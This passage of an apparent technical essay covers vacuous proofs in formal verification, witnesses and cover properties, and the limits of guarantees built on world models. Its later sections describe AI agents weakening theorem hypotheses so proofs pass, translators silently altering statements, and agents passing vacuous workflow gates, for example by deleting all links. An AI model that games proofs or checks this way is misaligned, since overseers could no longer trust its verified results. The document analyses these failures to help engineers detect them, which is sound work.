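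The simple rule fails if several assumptions conflict only when taken together. Suppose the three assumptions about the bus are numbers 120, 480 and 910 in a list of 1,000. The first half contains two of them and the second half contains one, so requests can arrive in both runs and neither run reveals the conflict.

The engineer can still use halving to find the shortest initial stretch of the list that makes requests impossible, because adding constraints never brings back an execution that earlier ones excluded. The first search takes about ten runs and ends at constraint 910, which must therefore be part of the conflict. The engineer keeps 910 in force and repeats the search on the constraints before it, which leads to 480. A third search leads to 120. A final run with only these three constraints confirms the conflict, for a total of about 31 runs. Other conflicts may remain, so the engineer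 has to repeat the vacuity test after the repair.

Some tools make it unnecessary to search for the assumptions behind a vacuous result. Siemens says its coverage analysis lists them directly, as an unsatisfiable core does.

### Warnings that engineers ignore

Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that vacuous passes always indicated a real problem, but users of later tools often disagreed. Chechik and colleagues give the example of checking the property that a traffic light eventually turns green whenever a car arrives. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, so the test reports the property as vacuous even though the light works as intended. Engineers could strengthen the property, but they often apply one standard set of properties to many products and are reluctant to change it once everyone has agreed on it.

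Purandare and Somenzi found a case of vacuity that was purely a matter of notation in a model of philosophers who share chopsticks. The tool reported that a rule could be shorter, but the shorter version had exactly the same meaning. Ben-David and colleagues add that some definitions of vacuity take so much computation to check that a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Ben-David and Kupferman warn that designers who receive too many vacuity reports may ignore them all, including the important ones.

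Their remedy is to rank the warnings. They imagine a random run in which each signal is on or off with equal probability at every step, and calculate the probability that this run satisfies the altered formula. The lower the probability, the more urgent the warning. For G(req → F ready), the two altered formulas are at opposite ends of the scale:

- G ¬req requires the request signal to stay off forever. The probability that it stays off for 20 steps is already less than one in a million, and over an infinite run it is 0. This warning gets the highest rank.
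- G F ready requires "ready" to come on infinitely often, which happens with probability 1. This warning gets the lowest rank.

An exact calculation can be very slow for long formulas, so Ben-David and Kupferman also give a quick estimate that works upwards from the smallest parts. For instance, each signal gets a probability of ½, and the estimate for two parts joined by "and" is the product of their estimates. The result can be wrong when the parts depend on each other. For example, "p and not p" gets a probability of ¼, although the true value is 0.

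Ben-David and Kupferman prove that any formula of the form G ψ, the most common kind of property, has probability 0 or 1, so the ranking sorts warnings about such formulas into only two groups. They propose a refinement. They also caution that a low-ranked warning can be useful. For example, the designer may not have known that "ready" keeps coming on without requests.

Chechik and colleagues prefer to report vacuity only when the environment alone guarantees the property. Ben-David and Kupferman object that this misses some real faults, such as a controller error that prevents requests from ever reaching the controller.

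### Assumptions that are consistent but false

The tests give different results on the faulty assumptions about the corridor and the circuits:

| Assumption | Contradiction test | Vacuity test | Environment-only test | Unsatisfiable core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves at 1.5 m/s or less, and a courier at 2 m/s or more | detects | detects | detects | detects |
| No request ever arrives | misses | detects | detects | detects |
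| Nobody comes within 5 m of a moving robot | misses | misses | detects | detects |
| No packet is longer than 127 bytes | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| People move at 1.5 m/s or less, in a school | misses | misses | misses | misses |

The vacuity test misses the 5 m rule because the guarantee forbids the robot from moving and being touched at the same time. The test would give a warning only if the robot never moved or nobody ever touched it, even when it was parked, and neither is true.

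No improvement to these tests would help with the last row. Suppose a company installs the same robot in an office, where the limit of 1.5 m/s holds, and in a school, where running children exceed it. The model, assumptions and guarantee are identical in both buildings, so any test that uses only these files gives the same result for both and cannot show that the assumption is false in the school.

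Engineers can catch some bad assumptions by turning them into assertions. The proof assumes that no packet is longer than 127 bytes. In a simulation of the whole chip, or on a recording of real traffic, the same statement becomes a check that fails if a longer packet appears. The first 200-byte packet would then expose the fault that all four tests missed. Software engineers can similarly check the contracts of external libraries, which a verifier usually has to assume. In *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, Fedchin et al. point out that a wrong contract can introduce bugs into a verified program, and they look for these bugs by automatically testing the compiled program.

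A check on field data covers only what the data contain. If a camera records 3,000 people approaching the robot and none exceeds 1.5 m/s, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 people exceed that speed, provided that later visitors resemble those in the recording. In a building with 200 approaches a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still allow a violation every five days on average. An assumption such as "cancel eventually turns off" needs a deadline before anyone can check it against a recording.

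The check can also continue while the robot is in use. Its first alarm may come too late, because a jogger can reach the robot before it stops. But the operators then know that the proof does not apply to their building and can slow the robot down before the next jogger arrives.

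## Witnesses that show what a proof covers

None of those four tests detects the constraint that kept packets below 128 bytes. But an engineer who asks the tool for a run with a 200-byte packet immediately learns that the constraints forbid it. A witness is a run that satisfies the assumptions and exercises the property, and engineers usually have to request one.

A property such as "every request gets an acknowledgement" is a claim about all runs. A model checker that finds a run violating the property can return it as a counterexample. If the proof succeeds, the checker has no obvious run to return, because no single run can establish the claim. Kupferman (2006) notes in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that most model checkers add no information to a positive answer.

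Some tools support a proof with evidence other than a run. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes the "correctness witnesses" that competitions for verification software require. These typically list invariants, conditions that hold at every step, so that another program can check the proof. For the circuit that never receives a request, "the request signal is off" would be a valid invariant. The checking program would confirm the proof, and only a person who read the invariant might notice that no requests arrive.

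### How a tool finds an interesting witness

Beer and colleagues at IBM found problems with about 10 per cent of formulas by examining what they called interesting witnesses, which are runs of the model that satisfy the property non-vacuously. Their tool finds a witness by checking a second formula, which fails exactly when a witness exists.

Take the property "if p, then next, if q, then next r", or G(p → X(q → X r)). Suppose that the tool has proved it for some model. The search for a witness then works as follows:

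1. Replace r with "false", which gives G(p → X(q → X false)). Since "false" never holds, this formula means that q never comes directly after p.
2. Check the new formula on the same model. If it fails, the tool returns a counterexample, in which q comes directly after p.
3. Read the counterexample as a witness. It is a run of the model, so it satisfies the original property, and r must hold one step after q.

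The witness therefore has p, q and r in successive states. If the new formula passes instead, the same extra check shows that the original proof was vacuous, because q never comes directly after p in any run.

Because the property holds in the model, every run violates its negation, so a model checker given the negation can return any run as a counterexample. Many model checkers look for the shortest counterexample and are therefore likely to return a run in which p never occurs.

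This witness doesn't show that p matters. If a wiring fault keeps r on permanently, the property passes and the tool can still find a run with p, q and r in successive states. The vacuity test that replaces p with "true" would give a warning here.

### Cover properties

Engineers can also write a cover property, which names a situation and has the tool search for a run that reaches it. The Kani blog (2023) explains that Kani, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, treats "cover c" roughly as the claim "c never happens" and looks for a counterexample. Negation works here because c is a specific situation, such as p, q and r in successive states. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* adds that all the assumptions hold in any run the solver generates, so a cover property also tests what the assumptions allow.

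The Kani blog gives an example with a program that generates lists of five numbers. In every stretch of neighbouring numbers, the last must be at least as large as the sum of the others. Kani checks every stretch that satisfies two assumptions about where it starts and ends, and the proof passes. A cover property for an empty stretch succeeds, but one for the whole list is unreachable.

The mistake was in how the end of a stretch was defined. The program's notation leaves out the number at the end position, and an assumption required that position to be within the list, so no stretch could include the last number. The proof covered only 10 of the 15 non-empty stretches. It would also have succeeded for a program that always returned 5, 8, 20, 57, 70, although 20 + 57 is more than 70.

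One repair is to include the number at the end position. This makes the whole list reachable but excludes the empty stretch, as the other cover property shows. If the engineer relaxes the assumption instead, both cover properties succeed, and the proof correctly fails for the bad list. With only one of the two cover properties, the engineer would have missed one of these mistakes.

Engineers can choose cover properties based on what the system is for. On ZipCPU, Gisselquist recommends covering every operation a component should perform, and then its return to idle. For a cache, that includes requests for items it holds and items it doesn't, and several requests in quick succession. He once skipped this step for part of a debugging circuit because the part seemed too simple. On real hardware, that part sent the same character forever. He writes that a cover property for the return to idle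 after two operations should have caught the fault.

*Discover Over-Constraints by Leveraging Formal Tool*, by Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, uses cover properties to map which values of each input a set of constraints allows. Their software, built at the chip company NVIDIA, divides each input's range into sections, checks which sections the formal tool can reach, and subdivides those. Engineers then compare the map with the range they intended. For the packets, the map would show lengths from 128 to 255 as unreachable. The method found several over-constraints in a generator of test inputs for display hardware, though the paper does not report whether any had hidden a bug. The map covers one input at a time, so engineers need separate cover properties for combinations of inputs.

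The tool may also satisfy a cover property trivially. Certora's *Producing Positive Examples*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies financial programs, describes a user asking for a run in which somebody deposits money and immediately withdraws all of it. The tool may return a run in which the amount is zero. The user has to notice this and require a positive amount.

The largest projects have too many runs to inspect by hand. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a project to verify Rust's standard library checks more than 16,000 proof set-ups after every code change. It warns that engineers must review assumptions as carefully as the code. Cover properties can reduce this work, because the tool can rerun them automatically and alert someone when a change makes a situation unreachable.

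### When the tool cannot reach a situation

An unreachable cover property amounts to a successful proof that the situation never occurs, so the tool again returns no run to inspect. ZipCPU (2022) suggests several ways to find the cause:

- Cover the intermediate steps, to find the last one that the tool can reach.
- Review the input assumptions and disable any that look doubtful. If the situation becomes reachable, the new run often shows where the problem is.
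- Search more steps. Some of Gisselquist's designs needed only 4 steps for a proof but hundreds to reach a cover property.
- Try to prove that the situation never occurs. If this succeeds, a longer search won't help.

Gisselquist adds that engineers should check that the design comes out of reset, because he had recently assumed a permanent reset by accident. An unreachable situation can also be harmless. One of his proofs showed that the design didn't allow a certain combination of commands, which was not necessarily a fault.

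Verification Academy states that most design bugs missed by model checking in industry can be reduced to a failing cover property. It gives no data for this claim, and cover properties can reveal these bugs only if somebody thinks of the right property to cover.

### Scenarios for synthesized controllers

Engineers who synthesize a controller can also explore its behaviour without naming each situation. In *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration*, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) generate a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a finite sequence of inputs that the assumptions allow and the controller's responses.

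The method aims to cover every reachable pair of values. For example, if one variable is the robot's speed and another is whether it carries a box, each reachable combination of the two must appear in some scenario. The paper cites earlier research in which tests covering all pairs of values could typically detect between 47 and 97 per cent of a system's bugs. The algorithm repeatedly adds a state that contains pairs not yet covered. If no such state is one step away, it finds a path to one.

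Their small example is a robot that collects boxes on a grid of 36 squares and takes them to one corner. The controller has more than 8,000 reachable states, but 21 scenarios with 46 states in total cover all 342 pairs of values. The scenarios helped to find two faults:

- Ma’ayan and colleagues had accidentally typed "and" instead of "or" in a guarantee. The robot could therefore drop a box anywhere along two edges of the grid, and one scenario showed it doing so.
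- In reality, a box falls off if the robot carries it at speed 3. The specification didn't mention this, but the scenarios were certain to include a robot carrying a box at that speed.

To measure how well the method finds missing guarantees, Ma’ayan and colleagues removed one safety guarantee at a time from seven specifications and synthesized a new controller each time. The mutation score is the percentage of removed guarantees that at least one scenario violated. They compared their scenarios with random ones of the same total size:

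| Specification | Reachable states | States in the scenarios | Score, systematic | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirportShuttle | 4 × 10⁹ | 93 | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| Junction2 | 8 × 10¹³ | 33 | 71.4% | 21.4% |
| RoboticArm | 4 × 10⁶ | 110 | 86.2% | 92.4% |
| SimpleVehicle | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 136 | 84.5% | 52.5% |
| GenBuf5 | 2 × 10⁵ | 36 | 83.1% | 53.1% |
| GenBuf10 | 4 × 10⁷ | 100 | 89.0% | 39.7% |
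| GenBuf20 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 172 | 92.8% | 17.0% |

The systematic scenarios score about 86 per cent on average and the random ones about 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. However, the three GenBuf specifications are versions of one design in different sizes, and without them the ratio is about 1.4. For RoboticArm, the random scenarios score higher. Ma’ayan and colleagues also caution that removing a whole guarantee may not resemble the mistakes engineers make.

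They therefore also tested the method on real mistakes. Ten pairs of students had three weeks to specify the traffic lights at a junction. Every team tested its work with random simulations and submitted a version it considered correct. The teams then received the scenario tool, and nine of the ten found new bugs. In one team's junction, a car turned across a crossing while pedestrians were on it, because the team had confused the variables for two lanes.

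This is good evidence that the tool helps people notice mistakes. But no team re-examined its specification without the tool, so a second look alone may account for some of the discoveries.

Another team found that cars could collide if the junction started in "freeze mode" and repaired the specification by adding an assumption. The collisions disappeared from the simulation, but a real junction would be safe only if the assumption were true there.

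### What witnesses leave open

A witness shows that the assumptions are satisfiable and that the situation it reaches is possible in the model. It doesn't show that the assumptions are broad enough, as the ordinary run with a 60-byte packet illustrated.

Generating more scenarios does not solve this problem, because Ma'ayan and colleagues' scenarios never violate the written assumptions. If somebody adds the assumption that boxes appear only in the first three of the grid's six columns, the number of pairs to cover falls from 342 to at most 273, and the tool still reports full coverage. The engineer has to notice that no box appears in the other three columns.

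A witness may also be physically impossible. For example, the box-carrying robot can deliver a box at speed 3 in its model, but a real box would fall off on the way. People will notice the fault only if they run the scenario on a real robot or an accurate simulator, or already know about the problem. The students tested their junctions in simulators they had written themselves, so the study could not test whether the scenarios reveal false beliefs about a real junction. A finite witness can also stop just before a dead end, so it may have no legal continuation.

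People can misjudge a witness too, especially if they take the system's own output as the standard. Delmas and colleagues describe a bug in Hifitime, a library for calculating times and dates, that gave wrong results for some negative durations longer than a century. One of the library's tests had the wrong result as its expected value, so the developers had to fix the test as well as the program.

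### A set of witnesses for a world model

These limits suggest what developers should publish with a proof about an AI system and its world model. A run in which the system does its job and nothing threatens to go wrong would be weak evidence. A more useful set would contain:

- **Runs that approach the hazard.** Auditors could ask the tool how close a run can come to violating the safety specification. If every run stays far away, the system may have a large margin, or the assumptions may exclude the danger.
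- **Runs in which the safeguard must act.** To confirm that it matters, auditors could disable the safeguard and keep the surroundings' behaviour the same. The run should now end in harm.
- **Replays of recorded incidents.** Auditors could enter what people and equipment did in a real incident and check whether the model permits it. If the model rules it out, an assumption is false or too narrow. If the model uses probabilities, auditors could check whether it treats the incident as almost impossible.

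The people in a recording were reacting to a different system, and they might have acted differently with the new one. A replay is therefore reliable evidence only up to the point where the new system first acts differently from the old one. Whoever wrote the assumptions should not also choose the witnesses, since that person is likely to overlook the same situations twice.

For the corridor robot, auditors could ask for a run in which a person comes within 1 m of the robot while it is moving. The original assumptions allow this, because a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s is 1 m away when it has slowed to about 0.3 m/s. Under the added assumption that nobody comes within 5 m of a moving robot, the tool cannot produce that run or any run in which the robot brakes for a person, so asking for either would expose the assumption. To find that the 1.5 m/s limit is false in a school,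 the auditors would need a recording of a child running down the corridor, which the model would reject.

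## Proofs and assumptions written by AI

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the assumptions and software searched for the proof. Language models can now write the program, its specification and the proof, and pass the result to a proof checker. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. But it accepts any hypothesis, because proving a theorem of the form A → G doesn't require proving that A is true.

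Suppose a program has a bug, and an AI agent makes 100 attempts to state and prove that the program is correct. In 98 attempts it states the right theorem. In the other 2 it accidentally adds a hypothesis that excludes the inputs that trigger the bug. The 98 attempts all fail because the theorem is false, so only the other 2 can pass. Every proof that passes is therefore misleading, even though the agent rarely makes this mistake.

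The problem gets worse when an agent can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of including such a hypothesis, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of including one at least once. Developers who reward a model during training for every proof that passes also reward it for using these hypotheses.

### What a proof checker can catch

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, mainly by cutting its cost. The original seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C, about half a person-day per line of C. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is small and itself verified,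 so he considers it virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass.

He accepts that the hard part then becomes writing the specification, which still takes expertise and careful thought. But he expects specifications to be much quicker to write than proofs, and suggests that AI agents could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose details, which he calls "a manageable risk".

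Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are less confident about that last step. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services. They agree that AI makes proofs easier to produce and finds real bugs, but warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof "has an incentive to weaken the statement rather than find the bug". The disagreement is about where errors in specifications come from. A careful reader can keep them to an acceptable level if they are ordinary slips in translation, but if they survive because they made a proof possible, they will be most common where the program is wrong. Kleppmann argues that invalid steps are harmless because the agent can retry, but retries also give the agent more chances to find an assumption that makes the proof possible.

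*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, which explicitly responds to Kleppmann's article, raises a different objection. It argues that AI-written specifications tend to state obvious properties and miss subtle ones, such as those about failures that involve several programs running at once or events many steps apart. The author reports seeing this in almost every such specification. This is one practitioner's impression, but no proof checker could detect the fault, because a proof of an obvious property is still valid.

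Kleppmann's confidence in the checker also needs a qualification, because a proof file can contain more than proof steps. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, a file can declare new axioms and run its own code during compilation. Anyone who receives a file from an AI has to check it for both.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a proof whose statement was easy to trust. Claude, the company's language model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and omits no steps. The company also compared the final statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and ran the proof through a second, independent checker. Fermat's claim fits on one line and mathematicians already agreed on what it means, whereas few software specifications are short or have an agreed meaning.

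### Contradictory hypotheses about the Fresnel zeros

Mathematical statements can go wrong too. The formula about Fresnel integrals, for example, had hypotheses that contradicted each other. Its source is a reference work on mathematical functions from NIST, the US standards institute. The formula concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral C, which are the complex numbers x + iy at which C equals 0. The zeros with x and y both positive are listed in order of increasing distance from 0, and the formula gives approximations of x and y for zeros far along the list.

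An AI agent turned this into a Lean theorem with four hypotheses about a list of numbers:

- Every number on the list is a zero of C.
- Every number on the list has positive x and positive y.
- Each number has a larger x than the one before.
- Every zero with positive x and y is on the list.

The mistake is in the third hypothesis, which orders the zeros by x instead of by absolute value. *Beyond LLM Judge* explains why no such list can exist:

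1. Far along the list, y approaches 0. By the source's formula, the hundredth zero is near 19.97 + 0.07i.
2. C has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is one too. There is therefore another zero near 0.07 + 19.97i, and later zeros have mirror images with even smaller x.
3. The values of x come as close to 0 as we like, so no zero has the smallest x.
4. If x increases along the list, the first number must have the smallest x of all. The list therefore cannot include every zero.

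The agent's proof compiled without errors, and the language-model judges and every other method in the study accepted the theorem as faithful.

The case led the team to devise a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition called VacQ, about which Lean has no information, and compiles the same proof again. A proof that depends on the conclusion should now fail, because no fact about Fresnel integrals implies VacQ. If the proof still compiles, it would work for any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

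The older contradiction test would be hard to apply here because the contradiction depends on where the zeros lie in the complex plane. The VacQ test does not have to find the contradiction if the AI's proof already contains it. But it requires a finished proof and can miss some vacuous ones. For example, a proof might use the contradiction to derive the original conclusion as an intermediate result, then cite that result in its last step. That step would not prove VacQ, so the proof would fail to compile and the test would give no warning.

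The team applied their vacuity checks to three existing collections of formal statements and got 39 warnings. Of these, 13 concerned statements already labelled incorrect, 5 revealed new defects and 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections contain no proofs, so the team could only check them for statements that trivial proof methods settle.

They also combined the vacuity checks with language-model judges and a numerical check, which computes both sides of a formula at sample points. In a set of 471 statements about special functions, the combined method accepted 105, of which 5 (4.8 per cent) were incorrect. A single judgement by GPT-5.5 accepted 178, of which 28 (15.7 per cent) were incorrect. However, the combined method also flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 18 per cent for the single judgement. It can still miss a formal statement that covers a narrower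 range of inputs than its source, which the paper describes as a common failure.

### How often AI-written specifications go wrong

Tolmach and Klaus give a simpler example of an impossible hypothesis, from a 2026 study of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave one of these systems, Kimina, the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained translators in the study made changes of this kind without flagging them, and those that were best at translating true statements did so most.

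Other studies measured how often AI-written specifications pass a basic check and how often they pass a harder one. Tolmach and Klaus summarize the first two results below, and ScienceToStartup, a website that summarizes research papers, reports the third. TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, and CLEVER is a benchmark for verified programming.

| What the AI wrote | Basic check | More demanding check |
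|---|---|---|
| Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics | 89.5% compile | 60.5% are faithful to the source |
| TLA+ models of real software | nearly 100% have correct syntax | about 46% conformance to the code |
| Specifications for CLEVER's problems | 98.8% are "arguably valid" | 81.3% also pass CLEVER's own scoring |

These rates come from different tasks and different definitions of success, so they don't combine into one error rate. The CLEVER result is evidence that language models can write specifications, and the gap between its two figures partly reflects disagreement about which specifications are correct. The lowest score is for writing models of existing software, which also requires the AI to describe accurately what somebody else built.

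In that study, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how Etcd, a widely used database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, a model of the ZooKeeper coordination service kept old votes that the real program overwrites. An engineer could learn little about the real software from a proof about either model.

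Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures. A missing input assumption tends to make the proof fail, but a specification that accepts wrong outputs is easier to prove.

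### Freezing the contract before writing the code

In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate verified Dafny programs from programming-contest problems. They found that the model often wrote specifications with guarantees that were too weak, and that repeated rounds of error correction weakened them further.

One way to prevent a model from adding assumptions or dropping guarantees when it writes a proof is to fix both in advance. In the first stage, a language model writes a contract, which consists of conditions on the inputs, guarantees about the outputs, and test cases. In the second stage, a model writes the program and its proof. It may also write out the contract again, because the models had trouble producing the rest without it. The software then checks that the new contract has exactly the same input conditions and at least all the original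 guarantees.

Before freezing a contract, Bakšys and colleagues test it on known answers. One of their programs decides whether a word is a palindrome, so the answer for "aba" should be true. They first check whether the contract permits this answer. If it doesn't, the contract is wrong or too strict. They then change the answer to false and check whether the contract rejects it. A contract that required "true" only for words of at most one letter would permit both answers for "aba", so it is too weak. Another language model uses these checks to judge the contract.

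Freezing also preserves any mistake that these checks miss. The paper prints two test cases for this program, which use words of 3 and 20 letters. A contract that assumed words of at most 20 letters would be consistent with both, and the second stage would have to keep that assumption.

The quality of these contracts also affects models trained on them. The pipeline produced 2,751 verified programs, which the team broke down into about 19,000 training examples. After a small language model was trained on these examples, its score on one benchmark for writing verified programs rose from 15.8 to 65.8 per cent. If many of the contracts in such data were too weak, the model could learn to write weak contracts.

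### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Engineers can also base the specification on something that already exists, so that the AI doesn't choose what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof started from a fuzz test in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary input from a fuzzer to a library.

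The team turned these tests into claims about every permitted input: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries.
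- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a single thread and has all its code in one file, so it loads no other libraries while running.
- It runs on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory.

OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs do not cover abnormal behaviour by real hardware.

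Each limit allows some bugs to remain. A 32-bit counter of input bytes overflows at 4 GB, which is 64 times the input limit, so the proofs would not cover a crash caused by that overflow. The proofs also do not show that a library's output is correct. Because they are about compiled programs, nobody has to trust the compiler, but this is true only for the RISC-V version. A phone or laptop with another type of processor runs different machine code.

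The proofs are too long for anyone to review by reading them. According to OpenNET, they contain about 180 million lines, which would take 5.7 years to read nonstop at one line per second. Reviewers can concentrate on the much smaller trusted base, which includes the specifications and the model of the computer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the trusted components that were not already public, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to verify the work. It is also publishing specifications that Claude failed to prove. Reviewers can compare these with the specifications Claude did prove to see whether the proved ones assume more.

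Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Finding them is evidence that the specifications were not vacuous, because the assumptions must have allowed the runs in which the bugs occurred. But when Claude changed a library before proving it safe, the proof applies only to the changed version.

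In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The team tested that description by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases.

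### Agent workflows that pass empty checks

Most work by AI agents comes with no formal proof. In the most widely used agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished, according to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). A more careful workflow adds a gate, an automatic check that the result must pass before the next step begins. Many verification tools can warn that a property passed vacuously, but an ordinary gate returns only "pass" or "fail".

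A gate is vacuous if it is satisfied whenever the thing it checks is absent. For example, if a gate requires every link in a report to work, an agent can pass it by deleting all the links. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own catalogue of 69 agent loops and found 47 faulty gates of this kind, all in code that had shipped and passed review. The count comes from one team's catalogue, but it shows that human reviewers can repeatedly miss the problem.

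In one case, a gate meant to catch invented legal citations accepted an invented citation. The gate used the same list of genuine cases to check citations and to decide what a citation looks like. If an agent attributed an invented case to a series of law reports not on the list, the gate did not recognize it as a citation and never checked it. The rule about citations held because nothing triggered it, as with the circuit that received no requests.

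Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates and tested them on agents' work that the team had deliberately damaged. The repaired gates rejected all 209 damaged results. But the team had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs, so they stopped changing the gates and tested them on new kinds. The gates accepted 23.3 per cent of the results damaged in these new ways.

A gate with that error rate gives little protection against an agent that can keep trying. If every attempt is bad and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three attempts is 1 − 0.767³, or about 55 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that learns from each rejection could succeed more often than that.

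The same study found a related fault, self-attestation, in which the agent or program being checked supplies the value that the gate relies on. For example, one test was meant to check a platform's policy on installing software but got the answer from a stand-in for the platform. Requiring that the thing to be checked exists fixes a vacuous gate, but it would not help with self-attestation, where nothing is missing. The gate has to get its information from a source that the agent cannot change.

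## What the record means for guarantees built on world models

A guarantee relative to a world model can fail in the same ways as the proofs described so far, because the verifier takes the model as given. Engineers can apply many existing tests to world models, such as searching for contradictions and requesting witnesses. But comparing a model of people, markets or biology with reality is usually much harder than comparing a model of a chip with the chip.

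### From written standards to predictions

AXI4, the bus standard in the deadlock example, defines what each component may do. An engineer can check an assumption about the bus against the standard, and if a component breaks the rules, its designers have to fix it. An assumption about a market or a virus is only a prediction, because there is no standard to check it against and no way to make a virus behave as assumed.

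Testers can use written standards to decide what to try. But the standards don't remove the problem, since a verified system can still run on a protocol that breaks its assumptions, as Chapar did on UDP.

Research on physical machines is already a step away from written standards. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on systems such as robots and cars, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They describe the step from paper to reality with the formula

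(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x the data used to design it, w the real system, e its surroundings, and u all four together. A proof establishes that the model satisfies the guarantee on paper (Ĝ). The real system then has the guarantee G if the assumptions A also hold for this pairing of model and world, which the proof does not establish.

In the survey by Li and colleagues, 53.8 per cent of the labels given to assumptions concerned the model itself, such as its mathematical form. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 per cent, although a robot can't avoid a person it fails to detect. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because the survey left out research on how people interact with such systems.

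A world model may also be learned from data, which makes its assumptions harder to find. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. One reason is that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, and the model wrongly rates 10 of them as safe and better than all the others. The model is right about 99.9 per cent of the plans, but the planner will choose one of the 10.

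Wang and colleagues add that a learned model may keep the information needed to predict rewards but lose information needed for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe, such as the presence of an obstacle that has moved out of view.

Finally, a capable system can change its surroundings so much that the model no longer describes them. A robot could do this by exploiting its specification and parking in front of a door, but it can also happen without such exploitation. A trading program may learn how prices move while its orders are small, then place orders large enough to move them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume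 conditions will change.

### A bound on the probability of harm

The guarantee for an AI system may be an upper bound on the probability of harm. Such a bound holds inside the world model, so anyone who wants to know the real risk has to add the chance that the model is wrong. If A means that the model's assumptions hold, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A).

Harm can happen either while the environment assumption A holds or while it fails. The first case has probability at most P(harm | A), which a proof can bound, and the second has probability at most P(not A).

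Suppose a proof shows that P(harm | A) is at most one in a million, but the assumptions A have a 1 per cent chance of failing. The probability of harm is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. A proof that reduced the first term to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1 per cent, while halving the second term would almost halve the bound. A developer who quotes "one in a million" without estimating P(not A) omits nearly all of the bound.

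The true risk may be lower, because a system can behave well even when the proof's assumptions fail, but the proof doesn't show how often that happens.

A long list of assumptions weakens a guarantee. P(not A), the probability that at least one assumption fails, is at most the sum of the individual probabilities of failure, so with 20 assumptions that each fail with probability 0.1 per cent, it could be as high as 2 per cent. This bound holds even if the failures are related.

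P(not A) can also mean either how often an assumption fails or how likely it is to be wrong altogether. If a floor is wet on 1 per cent of days, the failures are spread out and the operators can learn from the first ones. If experts are 99 per cent confident that a model of toxicity is correct, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong in every copy of the AI system at the same time, and a thousand successful runs on familiar chemicals may not expose the error. The second kind of failure matters more for catastrophic risks.

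Estimating a small P(not A) takes a lot of data. The camera in the corridor needed 3,000 observations without a violation to support a rate of one in 1,000, and a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million. The data must also come from conditions like those the new system will create, which is hard to ensure if the system is meant to do something new.

### What wider sets of models cost

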